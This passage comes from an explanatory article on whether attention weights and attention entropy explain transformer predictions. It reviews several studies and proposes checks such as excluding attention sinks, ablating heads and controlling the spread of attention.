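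Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so a trained model might never produce those weights. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then used the weights from these models and from normally trained ones to guide a simpler network that read each word on its own. The normally learned weights helped it more, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so those tasks couldn't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

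Later work with transformers also gave mixed results. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on nested operations such as finding the largest number in a list. In the last few layers, most of the attention often went to the number that was the answer, so the researchers could predict the model's output from a picture of the weights. BERT also learned to name the winner of a game of noughts and crosses with 100% accuracy, but its attention weights on that task did not show the two-dimensional patterns that decide the game.

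In 2026, Cunningham and Muça Cirone revisited the dispute using four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens of a text by importance using four measures, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much the predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst measure for finding the tokens that mattered, even with sinks excluded. Including vector length improved the ranking, and including direction improved it most. These results support a position between the two sides of the 2019 dispute, that attention weights contain useful information but leave out too much to explain a prediction by themselves.

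Entropy contains even less information than the weights. Shuffling the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, leaves entropy unchanged, so if a shuffle changes the prediction, a change in entropy can't be the reason.

### Stopping attention at different depths

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) ran Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, on the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". From a chosen layer onwards, they discarded the attention output at every position except the last. During this intervention, they measured the model's uncertainty about the next token and the average attention entropy in the top 12 layers.

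The model's uncertainty at the word "recognition" was normally 2.07 nats. Stopping attention from layer 2 raised uncertainty to 7.20 nats, but stopping it from layer 3 raised uncertainty only to 2.92 nats. Attention entropy in the top layers was also much lower when attention was stopped from layer 3. These numbers alone don't establish that more focused attention made the model more certain.

The heads in the top layers still computed attention weights, but the intervention discarded their output at "recognition", so their entropy could not have affected the prediction there. Both quantities must have changed because of what the model had done in earlier layers. Nishikawa and colleagues call attention entropy "descriptive rather than causal" and warn that a change in it may be a consequence of other changes in the model.

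The experiment also shows that the role of attention varies between tokens. Stopping attention from layer 12 onward still raised uncertainty from 4.66 to 7.03 nats at "symbolic", but raised it only to 2.60 nats at "recognition". A test with another prompt compared stopping attention at all positions with stopping the feed-forward blocks, both from layer 4 onward. The model's original first choice for the next word fell to rank 8 without attention and to rank 112 without the feed-forward blocks. A wrong answer can therefore come from the feed-forward blocks, which attention entropy doesn't measure.

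The study presents results for one model and two prompts, and discarding a component's output can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. The warning about entropy still holds despite these limits, because one case is enough to show that entropy and predictions can change together without one causing the other.

Entropy can be useful without being a cause. Xu and colleagues used changes in estimated entropy from one stretch of text to the next to decide how much of each head's attention to compute. This made Llama 3.1 8B and similar models up to 2.39 times faster on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. On LongBench, Llama's average score fell only from 48.9 to 48.6.

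### Checks that make an entropy finding informative

Here are four ways in which a head could distribute its weight over a row of 24 positions, with a sink at position 1 and a target elsewhere:

| Head | Entropy (nats) | Entropy without the sink (nats) | Weight on sink | Weight on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: 0.9 on the sink, the rest even | 0.64 | 3.14 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Weakly active: 0.9 on the sink, 0.1 on the target | 0.33 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
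| Retrieving: 0.9 on the target, the rest even | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.004 | 0.90 |
| Averaging: even over all positions | 3.18 | 3.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With the sink included, the idle head has the same entropy as the retrieving head. Excluding the sink makes its entropy similar to the averaging head's, so neither value is enough by itself. Even together, the two values don't show whether a focused head attends to the target or to a lure, so researchers should also report the attention weight on the target.

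Researchers also need these values for each head separately, since the average of an idle head and an averaging head describes neither. Heads can change their behaviour from text to text, so researchers should measure the values on the same trials as the errors they want to explain. To find sinks, they can look for positions or token types that receive a lot of weight across unrelated texts, then check the length of their value vectors. A sink with a long value vector may carry information, so researchers need to test its contribution separately.

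The next check is ablation, removing a head's contribution to see whether the answer changes. Replacing the head's output with its average over other inputs, as Gong did, disrupts the model less than setting it to zero. If the answer stays the same, the head's entropy is unlikely to explain an error, although other heads may have supplied the same information. If the answer changes, the head matters, but its entropy may still be irrelevant.

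To test the effect of entropy itself, researchers would have to change the spread of attention without changing the weight on the target. In row 24, for example, they could fix the target's weight at 0.5 and put the other half either on one lure or evenly on the 23 other positions. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 2.26 in the second. If the spread causes errors, the model should make more of them in the second case. If it makes more in the first, the content of the positions that receive the other half matters more than the spread.
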